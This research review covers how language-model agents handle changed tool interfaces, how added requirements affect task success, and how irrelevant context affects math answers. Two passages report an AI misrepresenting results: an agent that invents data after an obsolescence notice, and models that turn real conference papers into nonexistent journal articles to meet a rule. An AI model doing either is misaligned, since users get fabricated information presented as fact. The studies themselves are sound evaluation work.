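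The marking program compares values just as strictly after the names are translated. Chattopadhyay and colleagues inspected 13 calls from three other models that were still marked wrong after an attempted repair, and judged 11 to be essentially correct. For example, the program had rejected "the office" where the gold call had "Office", and "AI" where the gold call had "artificial intelligence".

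### Rejected calls, wrong tools and failed tasks

A failed booking can mean quite different things.

| Call after the change | What happens |
|---|---|
| `book_room` with the old field `people` | The software rejects the call, and the agent may get another try |
| `hold_room` with every field correct | The call works, but the room becomes free again after 30 minutes |
| `book_room` with every field correct | The call works, but the agent then tells the user the wrong time |

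A wrong value can also go unnoticed. If the model writes the new date as `11/03/2026`, the software will accept it and book the room for 11 March.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues score the tool call itself, so their results don't reflect mistakes an agent makes after a correct call. Other benchmarks score the finished task, for example by checking whether the right booking is in the database. This is closer to what a user cares about, but the score alone doesn't show whether an agent that failed chose the wrong tool, filled in a field wrongly or made a mistake later. An agent that recovers from a rejected call also passes this kind of test, though it would fail a test of its first call.

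### Which part of the interface matters

The interface-drift study mainly tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, at temperature zero. The model answered 300 items from DICE-BENCH, where the details of a request are scattered through a conversation, and 200 single-turn requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The changes on DICE-BENCH were mild. They added outdated examples or marketing language to the tool descriptions, renamed or reordered the fields, and added one tool with an overlapping description. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

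| Change on DICE-BENCH | Original interface | Changed interface | Net loss, in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 76.0 | 74.7 | 4 |
| Schema only | 76.7 | 76.0 | 2 |
| Added tool only | 75.7 | 71.0 | 14 |
| All three | 76.3 | 71.3 | 15 |

The original interface was the same in every row, but its score still varied by three items between runs. Changing the description or the schema lowered the score by about that much, so those losses could be noise. The added tool seems to account for nearly all of the drop in score.

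But every DICE-BENCH item originally came with only one tool, so adding a second introduced a choice. Going from 20 tools to 21 might do much less harm.

Few of the errors look like calls to the wrong tool, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the problem as confusion between tools. In their main DICE-BENCH run, the combined change made the model fail 22 items it had solved before. In 20 of these, the call was invalid or incomplete, and in the other two, an otherwise valid call had a wrong value. Many invalid calls in the study had no tool name. The extra tool may therefore have made the model less likely to produce a complete call, without often leading it to call the wrong tool.

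The changes on BFCL were heavier. They included three added tools and made the model fail 45 items it had previously solved. The researchers didn't test the three parts separately on BFCL, so the finding that schema changes do little harm rests on the milder DICE-BENCH changes. The score of GPT-4o mini, an older commercial model, fell only from 86.5 to 84.0 per cent on the same BFCL test.

These artificial changes resemble some that developers make. Of 11 entries that the researchers checked in Notion's and Stripe's change logs, six matched the study's description or schema operators and three were similar to adding a tool. The other two were larger restructurings that the study doesn't cover.

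### Repairing a failed call

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested a way to repair failed calls without retraining the model. A program first checks the tool's name, the required fields and the structure of the arguments. If the call has no tool name, the model sees the available tools again and has to pick one. If the call is still invalid, the model receives the original request, a short summary of the tool, its faulty call and a list of the errors, and gets one chance to correct it.

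The researchers compared this method with two simpler ones on Qwen3.5-9B to test whether a second attempt alone would have been enough. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Second attempt | DICE-BENCH | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 59.0 |
| The same prompt again | 72.7 | 61.0 |
| A warning that the call was invalid, with a list of tool names | 75.3 | 62.5 |
| Full repair | 81.3 | 79.5 |

Much of the gain from repair seems to come from the specific list of errors. In the main runs, repair fixed 19 of the 22 new failures on DICE-BENCH and 33 of the 45 on BFCL, and it broke no correct calls. It also fixed 10 DICE-BENCH items and 12 BFCL items that the model had failed even with the original interface. Because of these extra fixes, the repaired DICE-BENCH score is higher than the original one, and not all of the gain counts as recovery from the interface change.

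Repair worked about as well for the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose BFCL score rose from 63.5 to 84.5 per cent. Llama 4 Scout's score rose only from 63.5 to 66.5 per cent, because the model often left out the tool name and 43 calls still had no name the repair step could use. The method can't catch a valid call that does the wrong thing. For example, it would return a call with the old field `people` to be corrected, but it would accept a complete call to `hold_room`.

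### Accurate changes at three levels

Rabanser and colleagues tested changes to data formats and tool interfaces as part of a broader study of whether agents behave reliably. They defined three levels of severity, each including the changes from the level before.

| Level | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Naming style | `flight_number` becomes `flightNumber` |
| Medium | Date, time and number formats, and some restructuring | `14:00:00` becomes `2:00 PM`, and the result moves inside a field named `data` |
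| Severe | Abbreviations, added or removed nesting, and irrelevant text | `flight_number` becomes `flt_no` |

They used the medium level to test 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The score is a ratio with a ceiling of 1:

R_env = min(accuracy after the change / accuracy before it, 1).

A model that solves 20 tasks before the change and 19 after it scores 0.95. If it solves 21 instead, its score is capped at 1, so chance losses can lower the score but chance gains can't raise it above 1. Even so, most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test in which agents change flight bookings and a program checks the final database. Scores were also high on GAIA, a general assistant benchmark, but the changes there affected question wording and search-result layout.

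The τ-bench result is good evidence that recent models can handle ordinary changes to names and formats when the new interface describes them correctly. The result is imprecise because only 26 of the airline tasks had passed an earlier check for errors, so each task accounts for almost four percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that their changes don't include schema migrations or new versions of an API, the interface through which programs communicate. A new version might split one booking call into two, for example, and renaming fields wouldn't test whether an agent could adapt to that.

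### Missing, redundant and incorrect interfaces

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests interfaces that can contain errors. It alters one of four things: the user's request, the procedures to follow, the earlier conversation, or the "tool contract", meaning the tools' names, schemas and returned fields. Each alteration removes needed information, adds irrelevant information or makes some information incorrect, which gives 12 combinations. One language model writes the edits, and another checks that only one thing has changed and that the task has the same goal and can still be completed.

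Ten models attempted 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work, and 25 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks involving many applications. After the edits, average scores fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. Among the stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6 on APEX-Agents and Claude Opus 5 from 81.0 to 68.2. These scores combine all 12 kinds of edit, so they don't show the effect of the tool changes alone.

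The researchers give a breakdown of the tool edits for only one model, Hunyuan-3-High.

| Edit | Cases | Drop in success, in points | Net tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a tool's description | 19 | 21.1 | 4 |
| Change the list of values a field accepts | 6 | 16.7 | 1 |
| Add a tool that doesn't exist | 23 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Remove a tool from the list | 19 | 5.3 | 1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the smallest edit, a new description, is the most damaging. That may be true, but the conclusion depends on a net loss of four tasks in that group, compared with one in each of the others. Each agent ran once per version, and the groups contain different tasks, so a few lucky or unlucky runs could change the ranking.

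Chattopadhyay and colleagues found the opposite. Adding a tool did most of the damage to performance, and changing a description did very little. Both studies can be right because they made different edits. An outdated example leaves the rest of a description accurate, whereas Xu and colleagues rewrote one description to say falsely that a file reader could open only certain types of file. An agent that relies on this description may never try the right tool, and no error message will correct it. An agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist will presumably get an error. It can then try something else if it is working on a long task, but not if it is marked on a single call.

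### Agents that went on calling the old tool

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how training affects an agent's response to new interfaces. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to use 12 tools to answer questions about places in Beijing. They trained one version to imitate correct solutions and another by reinforcement learning, in which the model tried to solve tasks and received a reward for correct answers in the right format.

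One test targeted the tool for adult ticket prices, `get_adult_cost_by_name`. The researchers kept the tool but changed its description to cover only service fees and explicitly exclude ticket prices. A new tool, `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, supplied those prices instead. They also ran a version in which the new name simply replaced the old one, which serves as a control. The table gives accuracy in per cent over 880 questions, measured at the end of training for the two trained versions.

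| Interface | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| New label for the part of the call that holds the arguments | 31.8 | 81.6 | 92.4 |
| Ticket tool has the new name | 30.0 | 78.5 | 87.7 |
| Ticket tool has the new name, and the old tool remains for service fees | 20.6 | 40.8 | 64.3 |

Changing only the tool's name lowered each trained agent's score by about four points. Keeping the old tool alongside the renamed one lowered the imitation-trained agent's score by another 38 points and the other agent's by another 23. Training made the agents much better at the original tasks, but their scores fell sharply when a familiar name no longer meant the same thing.

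The rate of calls to the old tool was 1.6 per cent for the untrained model, 23.4 per cent after imitation and 4.8 per cent after reinforcement learning. The agent seems to have learned from imitation to associate ticket prices with a particular tool name, and it kept using that name despite the new description. The reinforcement-learning agent did this much less often but still lost a lot of accuracy. It also made fewer calls per task, so it may sometimes have answered without looking up the price.

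In another test, the old tool returned a notice that it was obsolete, along with the name of its replacement. The imitation-trained agent tended to treat this notice as a successful result and invent the data it needed.

Lv and colleagues largely prevented these failures by including renamed tools, unexpected responses or tasks that had become impossible in 30 per cent of the training examples. At the end of training, keeping the old ticket tool reduced accuracy by 4 per cent in relative terms, compared with about 50 per cent without these examples. The experiment tested one small model on a narrow set of tasks, so the rates may not apply to current commercial models.

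### Is the model at fault, or the documentation?

Suppose the developer renames `people` to `party_size` in the schema but leaves an example in the description that still uses `people`. The schema and the example now contradict each other. The schema is the better guide because the software enforces it, but a human programmer in a hurry might well copy the example. If the model does the same, the call will fail, but this doesn't show that the model can't read a schema or book a room. Lin's experiment with contradictory field descriptions raised the same problem.

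A result from Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggests that the way the interface was presented caused many of the failures. They put a short summary of each tool at the start of the prompt, with the current names and types of its fields, and made no repairs. Qwen3.5-9B scored 81.0 per cent on the changed BFCL interfaces with this summary and 64.0 without it. Scores without it ranged from 58.0 to 64.5 between runs, so noise is unlikely to explain the gap. The summary can't have given the model any new ability, so the model must already have been able to make many of the calls it had been getting wrong. The summary might also have raised the score on the original interface, so the 17-point gain may not measure only the harm done by the change.

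To tell whether contradictory documentation or the new schema caused a failure, a tester can compare three versions of the tool: the original, a renamed version with correct documentation, and the renamed version with an outdated example. If the model fails only with the outdated example, the contradiction caused the failure. If it also fails on the renamed version with correct documentation, it probably hasn't adapted to the new schema. The same comparison would help with false tool descriptions, because an agent that avoids a tool described as unable to open a file is following its instructions.

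Ideally, an agent would notice when its instructions don't fit what it finds. Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs, across 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an edited version of a task it had completed in its original form. The edits changed the tools, the request, the procedures or the earlier conversation. In 27 of the runs, the agent expressed no doubt about any value or conclusion, and it never questioned whether its instructions or tools were faulty in the full set of 30.

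The old ticket tool is a clearer case of agent failure. Its description was accurate and explicitly ruled out what the agent used it for, and a suitable replacement was available. The untrained model rarely called the old tool, so the imitation-trained agent probably learned the habit in training.

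## Do unnecessary requirements make models fail?

Unnecessary requirements probably do make models fail some tasks they could otherwise solve, but the published figures are too high. In the main experiment, 15 small and medium-sized models failed an average of 13 per cent of the mathematics problems they had previously solved when they also had to meet five requirements taken from their own solutions. In a control test on six of these models, about half of the loss appeared when the instructions were only made longer.

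### Harmless, demanding and conflicting requirements

Suppose a model solves the shop problem by writing, "The boxes cost 96 euros. Delivery brings the total to 111 euros." A tester could then add any of these requirements.

| Added requirement | What it changes | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| "Use no exclamation marks." | Nothing, because the original solution has none | 111 |
| "Use no word containing the letter e." | The writing is much harder, since even "euros" and "delivery" are out | 111, in unusual wording |
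| "Leave delivery out of the total." | The question itself | 96 |

Only the ban on exclamation marks can isolate interference, which is harm caused by the mere presence of an instruction. The ban on the letter e makes the task harder, so a model may fail because of the added difficulty. The instruction about delivery conflicts with the original question, so a model that still answers 111 has not followed it.

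Models can also fail a demanding requirement in quite different ways. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes a test that forbids the use of a particular letter. In 443 of its 493 failures, GPT-5.2 refused the task as infeasible and used the letter while explaining why. Claude 4.6 Opus refused in only one of its 189 failures and usually attempted the task but used the letter by mistake. A program that checks only for the letter would count both as the same mistake.

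Sometimes a model can't meet a requirement truthfully. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) required models to recommend only journal articles in computer science, a field that publishes much of its work at conferences. Models without extended reasoning tended to break the rule by naming real conference papers. Reasoning models broke it less often, but in 11 to 13 per cent of cases they distorted a known fact to comply, for example by turning a real conference paper into a nonexistent journal article. Admitting that they couldn't name a suitable article would have been better than either response.

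*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) takes questions that small models have already answered correctly and adds instructions that change the correct answer. A model that repeats its earlier answer fails this test, although it would pass one that added only harmless requirements, since those leave the correct answer unchanged.

### Requirements from a model's own solution

To find requirements that should be harmless, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took them from solutions that the model had already written. They gave each model a set of tasks and kept only the ones it solved. From each successful solution they derived up to five requirements, one each for method, length, style, keywords and structure. They then added these to the original instruction in random order and ran the model again.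 Their metric is

SustainScore = tasks solved both times / tasks solved the first time.

The requirements drawn from the two-sentence solution to the shop problem might include "write at least two sentences", "do not use the word 'metal'" and "find the cost of the goods, then add delivery", as well as a plain style and a single paragraph. Qi and colleagues call such requirements self-evident because the model has already shown that it can meet them and solve the task.

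Programs extracted the length and keyword requirements, and a language model, Qwen3-32B, described the method, style and structure. When the researchers checked 200 requirements by hand, 195 matched the original solution. Even at that rate, if errors are equally common in all five categories, about 12 per cent of tasks would have at least one requirement that the original solution did not meet.

The tests covered 1,000 mathematics problems, 1,200 multi-hop questions and about 300 programming tasks. A multi-hop question requires combining several facts, such as who directed a film and where that person was born. All 21 models ran at temperature zero with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The table gives SustainScores in per cent for some of the models.

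| Model | Mathematics | Multi-hop questions | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 94.8 | 77.4 | 90.1 | 87.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5 | 73.0 | 86.6 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.3 | 73.9 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |
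| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65.3 | 65.6 | 61.6 | 64.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average, 91.4 per cent, but still failed 15 per cent of the multi-hop questions it had answered correctly before. Following instructions well did not guarantee a high SustainScore. GPT-4.1 mini scored 90.9 per cent on IFEval, a standard test of instruction-following, but failed almost half of the programming tasks it had already solved.

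The code results need the most caution. Five of the six leading models have the same original accuracy on code, 77.1 per cent, which looks more like a copying error than a coincidence. The token limit may also have affected models that write out long reasoning. GLM-Z1-32B solved only 43.3 per cent of the programming tasks without added requirements, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B solved 65.3 per cent. If GLM-Z1-32B often ran out of tokens, a slightly longer response could have turned a success into a failure.

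### How much of the loss comes from the requirements?

The test keeps only tasks that the model solved once, so some of the loss comes from tasks it solved by luck. Qi and colleagues don't report rerunning the unchanged prompts, and a rerun at temperature zero would reveal few of these lucky successes anyway.

In the control, a language model expanded each mathematics problem to the length of the version with requirements, without adding information. This gives a better idea of how much of the loss is unrelated to the requirements. This table gives the percentage of previously solved problems that each model still solved.

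| Model | Longer wording only | Five requirements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7 | 86.5 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 87.2 | 5.4 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7 | 91.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2 | 90.3 | 2.9 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9 | 89.9 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5 | 91.3 | 4.2 |

With the unnecessary requirements added, Qwen3-32B failed 8.7 per cent of the 859 problems it had originally solved. It failed 4.5 per cent when the wording was made longer without adding requirements. The requirements therefore account for about 4.2 percentage points, or 36 problems. Averaged over the six models, the loss was 10.6 per cent with the requirements and 5.4 per cent with longer wording alone. Qi and colleagues call the loss from longer wording negligible, but it is about half of the loss with the requirements.

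The remaining 5.2 points are still good evidence of interference, since all six models did worse with the requirements than with the longer wording. The size of the effect is less certain because the control rewrites the question, whereas the requirements add text after the unchanged question. Neutral text added in the same place would be a closer control.

The published results for this control cover only mathematics, although the losses were larger on multi-hop questions and code. The prompt for expanding the text includes rules for multi-hop questions, but without results for them it is unclear how much of Claude's 15 per cent loss on those questions came from the requirements.

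That loss may not mean that Claude became less accurate overall, because SustainScore doesn't count questions that Claude originally missed but solved after the requirements were added. Claude originally answered 45.1 per cent of the multi-hop questions correctly, so losing 15 per cent of those would lower its accuracy by 6.8 percentage points. But if the requirements also led it to solve about one in eight of the questions it had missed, its accuracy would stay the same.

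### Does it matter which requirement, or how many?

Qi and colleagues also tested each type of requirement separately. The table gives the average SustainScore for the 15 models with up to 72 billion parameters. The last column gives the same models' average with all five requirements, calculated from their individual scores.

| Task | Length | Keyword | Style | Method | Structure | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
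| Mathematics | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.6 | 90.4 | 90.3 | 87.0 |
| Multi-hop questions | 70.1 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 74.9 | 77.4 | 68.4 |
| Code | 73.9 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 86.9 | 87.4 | 63.9 |

In mathematics, adding a single requirement lowered the success rate nearly as much as adding all five. With all five, the model kept 87 per cent of its successes; it would have kept only about 57 per cent if each requirement had caused its own separate failures. Much the same problems therefore seem to have failed whichever requirement the researchers added. The model may have only just solved these problems originally, so that almost any change to the prompt could make it fail.

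Some requirements prescribe a method, such as "compute each person's amount, then add them up". This describes a correct route to the answer, so it should help the model if it has any effect. When a requirement like this was the only one added, the models still failed almost 10 per cent of the mathematics problems they had solved without it. Instability is again a simpler explanation for much of this loss than distraction or bad phrasing, though a hint can have either problem.

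On code tasks, by contrast, length and keyword requirements hurt performance far more than the others, and combining all five hurt more than any one alone. A required keyword can end up in a function's name or disrupt how the program runs, so some of these supposedly harmless requirements may have interfered with the task itself.

In another experiment, eight models had to include between 1 and 16 keywords in their solutions to mathematics problems. They met over 94 per cent of these requirements on average but solved only about 84 per cent of the problems they had solved before. Most of the drop came with the first five keywords, after which the score levelled off. A test that checks only for the keywords would therefore miss many wrong answers. The levelling-off is also consistent with a limited group of borderline problems accounting for most of the failures.

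Rewriting the instruction did not reliably help. Qi and colleagues tried putting the requirements before the problem, telling the model to put correctness first, and telling it to think before writing an answer that met the requirements. Qwen3-32B kept between 91.2 and 91.4 per cent of its successes with every version of the instruction. GLM-Z1-32B dropped from 89.9 to 77.9 per cent when told to think first.

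### Wrong reasoning and wrong output

Qi and colleagues read 50 failed responses and found two main patterns. In some, the model made a reasoning error. In others, it found the right solution but broke a rule about the output or left something out.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a reasoning error on a problem about three people who own crabs. The added requirements included writing at least 18 sentences and using clear headings. Claude correctly worked out that the three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but then wrote that 40 + 36 + 46 = 86. The correct total is 122, and 86 is the sum without the 36. Claude then added a section to verify its answer, but checked only the three individual numbers, not the sum.

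Gemini 2.5 Flash had to write a function called `are_intervals_intersecting`, with the added requirement that function or variable names include "close". It named the function `are_close_intervals_intersecting`. The code correctly checks whether two intervals overlap, but a test that calls the function by its original name can't find it. The model failed to combine the two instructions, which it could have done by putting "close" in a variable name.

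In mathematics, Qi and colleagues had a language model re-mark the answers that the marking program had rejected. They counted a failure as an output error if this model judged the answer correct. Output errors were common among models that write out their reasoning, while models that answer directly made more reasoning errors. Part of the loss in mathematics is therefore due to the marking program rejecting correct answers, which also happens in tests of required formats.

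### Attention to the requirements

Models may fail because the unnecessary requirements distract them. Most current language models have a mechanism called attention, which gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes to the next step. Attention has many parts, called heads, each with its own weights.

At every step and for each head, Qi and colleagues found the smallest group of tokens that together received half of the attention. They then calculated

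constraint attention = share of that group that belongs to the requirements / share of the whole context that belongs to the requirements.

Suppose the requirements make up 20 per cent of the text so far. If ten tokens receive half of the attention and four of them are part of the requirements, the score is 0.4/0.2, or 2. A score of 1 means that the requirements make up the same share of these tokens as of the text. The researchers averaged the scores over all heads in the model's last four layers.

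Across seven models working on mathematics problems, failed responses had higher scores for attention to the requirements than successful ones at most steps, with the widest gap near the end. Qi and colleagues suggest that too much attention to the requirements may interfere with reasoning, but the association doesn't establish the cause. A requirement that is hard to meet could attract attention and also lead to errors. Attention may also return to the requirements after a model has made a mistake, because little calculation remains. To test the explanation, researchers could reduce attention to the requirements during generation and see whether the model solves more problems.

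*When Thinking Fails* (2025), an earlier study, found a different pattern. When step-by-step reasoning made models worse at following instructions, they generally paid less attention to the constraints while writing the answer. The two results are compatible because *When Thinking Fails* measured whether models met the constraints, while Qi and colleagues measured whether they solved the task. A model might forget a requirement if it pays too little attention to the constraints, and lose track of the problem if it pays too much. Both studies only observed attention, so neither shows that changing it would help.

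Training may also matter. On mathematics, a Qwen2.5-32B model trained with reinforcement learning kept 95.8 per cent of its successes, compared with 92.2 per cent for one trained on long worked solutions. But different teams trained these models on different data. The reinforcement-learning model also solved fewer problems initially, 72.0 per cent against 76.1 per cent, so it may have had fewer borderline successes to lose.

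### Is a self-evident requirement really harmless?

A model's first solution proves that a response meeting all the requirements exists, but not that such a response is easy to write on purpose. Someone who happens to write a 73-word email would need to plan and count to write another of exactly that length. Claude's first answer to the crab problem presumably had at least 18 sentences because the explanation happened to take that many. Once 18 was a required minimum, Claude had to keep track of length while solving the problem.

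Some of the requirements take almost no planning to meet. In a problem about crabs, a ban on the word "metal" should be very easy to obey if the original solution didn't contain that word. The published averages for keywords combine bans like this with requirements to include particular words. Reporting bans on unused words separately would give a much cleaner test of interference.

*One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that planning matters. The researchers asked seven models for explanations and advice while banning commas, bullet points, the word "the" and other common features. In side-by-side comparisons, the restricted answers were judged 17 to 48 per cent less comprehensive than unrestricted ones. For three of the models, the researchers also checked whether individual facts survived, and on average only half the facts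 did.

These bans weren't self-evident, because an ordinary explanation contains many commas. The models could often cope with the bans if they wrote freely first and then revised. Llama 3.1 8B's answers were 49 per cent of their usual length when it had to obey the ban from the start, but 96 per cent when it wrote an unrestricted answer and then rewrote it to obey the ban. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the models fail to plan a full answer under the ban. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the rewriting prompt also told the model to keep the answer comprehensive. Adding that instruction to the one-step prompt would show how much of the recovery came from rewriting. The experiment measured how full the answers were, so it doesn't show that a ban on commas would make a model get a sum wrong.

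### Other tests and newer models

Several other studies have tested whether added requirements lower task success, but their requirements didn't come from the model's own solutions, so none of the studies directly replicates SustainScore.

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, added formatting rules to benchmark questions, such as writing in capitals or ending with a set phrase. On grade-school mathematics, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 93.3 to 85.9 per cent, DeepSeek V3.1's from 87.8 to 84.4 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 94.4 to 83.3. All three also did worse on MMLU, but their scores on factual trivia barely changed. The abstract reports a much larger drop for o4-mini, from 93 to 27 per cent, but this compares one problem without a formatting rule to three problems in a row with a rule. The marking program took the last number in a response as the answer to a mathematics problem,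 so it could misread the answer if a formatting rule led the model to write another number afterwards.

In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added instructions about line length, documentation and similar matters to programming tasks. With five instructions, the average score of 31 models fell in relative terms by about 6 per cent on practical tasks and 6.6 per cent on contest problems. The researchers deliberately chose demanding instructions, dropping any that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90 per cent of the time with no loss of correctness, so the remaining ones were more likely to lower scores. Even so, Claude 4 Opus did 2 per cent better on the practical tasks with all five instructions in one prompt, though it did 9 per cent worse on the contest problems.

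Oddly, these demanding instructions seem to do less harm than the self-evident ones in Qi and colleagues' study, where the six leading models lost an average of 20 per cent of their successes on code. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures. Zhong and colleagues count tasks that a model newly solves as well as tasks it newly fails, and their token limit was four times as high. This is another reason to think that SustainScore overstates interference.

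Extra instructions seem to do little harm to agents that work on whole software projects. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents, including ones based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with and without a file of project instructions. The agents generally followed the instructions, and their success rates did not change significantly. Files written by a language model lowered success by 2 percentage points on one benchmark and 0.5 on the other, while files written by developers raised it by 2.4. The agents did more testing and exploring, and costs rose by about 20 per cent. The files also contain useful information, which could hide some harm from the instructions. A smaller study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also detected no improvement in correctness, but it covered only three projects and couldn't rule out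 an effect of up to 10 or 15 points.

There is less evidence on the latest models. In *SciMIF* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B were generally less accurate on science questions that came with additional requirements. *LIFT* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 on documents with different requirements for different sections. Each step up in the number of requirements for other sections lowered compliance with a given section's requirements by 1.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 and hardly at all for Kimi K3, but by 5.5 per cent for the much weaker GPT-5 nano. This suggests that stronger models are better at keeping separate instructions apart. But *LIFT* measures whether models follow the requirements, not whether the requirements make their answers less accurate.

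## Does irrelevant information change the answer?

Irrelevant information can change a model's answer, even when the added text is meaningless. In tests from 2024, one misleading clause made some models fail most of the grade-school problems they could otherwise solve. Newer models seem to handle such clauses much better. But unrelated text before a question still changes which questions they get right, often with little change in their average score.

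A model should ignore an irrelevant fact, such as "The shop opened in 1987." in the shop problem, so the tester marks only the answer. The model still has to follow an unnecessary requirement, such as "Use no exclamation marks.", so the tester must also check whether it did.

### From meaningless text to a tempting number

Irrelevant additions, or distractors, vary in how easily a model could mistake them for part of the problem. None of these changes the shop's total of 111 euros.

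| Added text | Connection with the problem |
|---|---|
| "trelk vopan siru quemb" and so on, before the question | None, and the text has no meaning |
| An unrelated web page, before the question | None, but the text has a meaning |
| "The shop owner's shoe size is 43." | A person connected with the shop, and a number |
| "The shop next door bought 9 boxes of paper." | The same subject, and a number of similar size |
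| "Five of the boxes are slightly smaller than the rest." | A detail about a quantity that the solution uses |

A model that leaves out the five smaller boxes will calculate 7 × 8 + 15 and answer 71. A tester can work out this wrong answer in advance and count how often it appears. Testers can't do this with meaningless text, because it doesn't lead to any particular wrong answer.

### One added sentence

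*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 problems from GSM8K. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. According to the added sentence, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica twenty years ago.

The templates for the irrelevant sentences varied whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned someone connected with a character in the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to those in the problem. The researchers checked that every sentence was acceptable English and did not change the solution. The full set, GSM-IC, has 58,052 problems, and the models answered a sample of 4,000.

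Both models are from OpenAI and are now very old. They ran at temperature zero with one worked example in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and method | Original problems | With an irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, step by step | 95.0 | 72.4 |
| code-davinci-002, splitting the problem into smaller questions | 94.0 | 77.5 |
| code-davinci-002, writing a program | 83.0 | 54.4 |
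| text-davinci-003, step by step | 80.0 | 68.4 |
| text-davinci-003, splitting the problem into smaller questions | 81.0 | 76.3 |

The topic of the irrelevant sentence mattered most. When code-davinci-002 worked step by step, it scored 63.1 per cent with on-topic sentences and 80.7 per cent with off-topic ones. The size of the number in the sentence changed the score by only about 4 points.

Even an off-topic sentence, such as one about a shoe size, seems to have lowered the score by 14 points. Part of that drop is probably a selection effect, because the test included only problems that at least one of the prompting methods had solved.

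Shi and colleagues also counted how many of the 100 problems a model solved with every irrelevant sentence they added. For code-davinci-002 working step by step, the figure was 6 per cent. Chance alone would make it low, because each problem appeared about 40 times in the sample. A model with a 95 per cent chance of success each time would solve only 13 per cent of the problems every time.

The added sentences rarely prevent a model from finding the right answer in repeated attempts. When the researchers sampled 20 step-by-step solutions to each problem, at least one was correct for 99.7 per cent of problems, and taking the most common answer raised accuracy from 72.4 to 88.1 per cent.

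Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems from graphs of linked quantities and added distractors at chosen points, which gave them finer control. Irrelevant context affected both the steps that models chose and the accuracy of their arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors made models more robust.

### Five small kiwis

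Mirzadeh and colleagues attached the distractor to a quantity in the problem. They named this part of GSM-Symbolic "GSM-NoOp", after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

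The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM-Symbolic problems without and with such a clause. The prompts contained eight worked examples.

| Model | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |

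These drops are far too large to be noise. The "up to 65%" in the abstract appears to be Phi-3-mini's fall, in percentage points, from its score on the original GSM8K test, so it also includes the effect of changing the names and numbers. The irrelevant clause alone accounts for about 63 points.

Worked examples didn't reliably help. In one experiment, the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause, so the model could see which steps it needed. Some models did no better, but others that were weaker on the ordinary problems improved a great deal. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning, and that examples can't easily fix this. The weaker models' improvement makes the second conclusion doubtful as a general rule. On GSM-IC, a single worked example containing an irrelevant sentence also raised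 code-davinci-002's step-by-step score from 72.4 to 76.8 per cent.

### Could the clause be relevant?

A blog post, *The grice that damned LLMs* (2024), objects that the kiwi clause might well be relevant in ordinary conversation. Paul Grice, the philosopher its title alludes to, argued that listeners expect speakers to mention only what matters. If a friend mentions that five kiwis were small, the listener may conclude that the small ones don't count, which would make 185 a reasonable answer.

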